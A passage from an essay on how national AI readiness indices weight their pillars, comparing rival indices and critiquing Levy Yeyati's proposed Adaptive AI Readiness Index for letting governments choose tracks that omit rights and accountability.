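An index can avoid weighting its pillars against each other by publishing a score for each one and no total. If one company leads another on every pillar, readers can still see which is ahead. If each leads on some pillars, the index doesn't rank them, which is frustrating for a minister who wants an answer. Journalists may also add up the scores, which weights the pillars equally without anyone having defended that choice.

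Adjustable weights let readers set the rate, but few will move the sliders, and a ministry can look for the setting that flatters it. A publisher could reduce this problem by reporting how often each country in a pair would lead. Ethiopia leads South Africa by 22.75 points on policy, and trails by 42.85 on civil society and 25.70 on enabling conditions. Of all the ways to divide the weight among the three pillars, the share that puts Ethiopia first is

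22.75 / (22.75 + 42.85) × 22.75 / (22.75 + 25.70) = 0.347 × 0.470 = 16%

GIRAI's weights fall within that 16%. The figure would help readers who suspect that a result depends on unusual weights. But it is not neutral, because it is calculated as if every division of the weights were equally reasonable, including those that give civil society 95% of the score.

Rival publishers can correct one another. The Fudan team noticed that most indices leave out help between countries, and GIRAI's researchers record abuses that the Fudan index omits. Alexandrova doubts that variety alone is enough. Well-being research already has several competing definitions, and researchers often pick one because it is convenient or customary in their field. AI indices now offer a similar choice, and governments can advertise whichever one rates them best. Producing more indices also uses money and researchers that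 could go toward better data.

### Letting governments choose the yardstick

None of these remedies gives the people being measured a say. Alexandrova recommends consulting them when a result depends on disputed values, and cites Britain's statistics office, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 how to measure national well-being. The resulting measure combined people's own reports of happiness with facts such as life expectancy. She admits that the careful group discussions she would prefer are expensive and might not work. An index of 195 countries also has no single public to consult.

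Levy Yeyati's proposed Adaptive AI Readiness Index would let each country set its own priorities. Every country would report on its capacity to adapt and on common foundations, such as electricity, digital skills and the government's ability to carry out complex policies. It would then choose among four tracks: innovation, economic growth, social resilience and development. Government, business and civil society would agree on the weights. Levy Yeyati rules out rankings, outside scoring and any link to loans, so that countries have no reason to "invest for the index". Uruguay, for example, could improve its digital services without having to outdo Estonia.

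The tracks would measure different things. A country on the innovation track might count founders who start again after a failed company, while one on the development track might measure how much AI has shortened the wait for public services. Like the old earthquake scales, such measures could be very useful locally but useless for ranking. Ohnesorge would warn that nobody has shown that measures built around each group's values can become precise quantities, but a ministry planning its next budget may not need that precision.

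Levy Yeyati would keep some comparability by running a conventional index, with six equally weighted pillars and a ranking, beside the adaptive one. That would undo part of the adaptive index's benefit, because newspapers would report the ranking and ministers who cared about rank would invest to raise their position in it instead.

His division between compulsory and optional parts also contains a political assumption. Fair algorithms, digital rights and democratic accountability all belong to the optional social resilience track, and neither the common foundations nor the measures of adaptive capacity cover them directly. Governments therefore have to report on state capacity but can leave out rights. A government that used face recognition against protesters could choose the innovation track and never report doing so.

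A ministry that wants to plan well has good reason to choose honest measures for its own index. But an index meant to hold a government to account needs a standard that the government can't drop when the results are bad, and the governments with the most to hide would gain the most from choosing their own. Giving civil society a share in setting the weights is a weak safeguard in countries where the government decides which groups may operate.

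A standard that a government chooses for itself can still bind it a little. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries set their own emissions targets but report on them under common rules and submit new ones every five years. Governments could likewise commit publicly to a track for a fixed period, so that parliaments and journalists, where they are free to do so, could hold them to it. Levy Yeyati could go further by adding a short compulsory section, scored by outsiders, on whether people harmed by a government algorithm can get its decision reversed. Some governments would then refuse to take part, and the rest would have to accept a value they had not chosen. Without such a section, the index would help governments plan, but citizens would need another index to judge them by.
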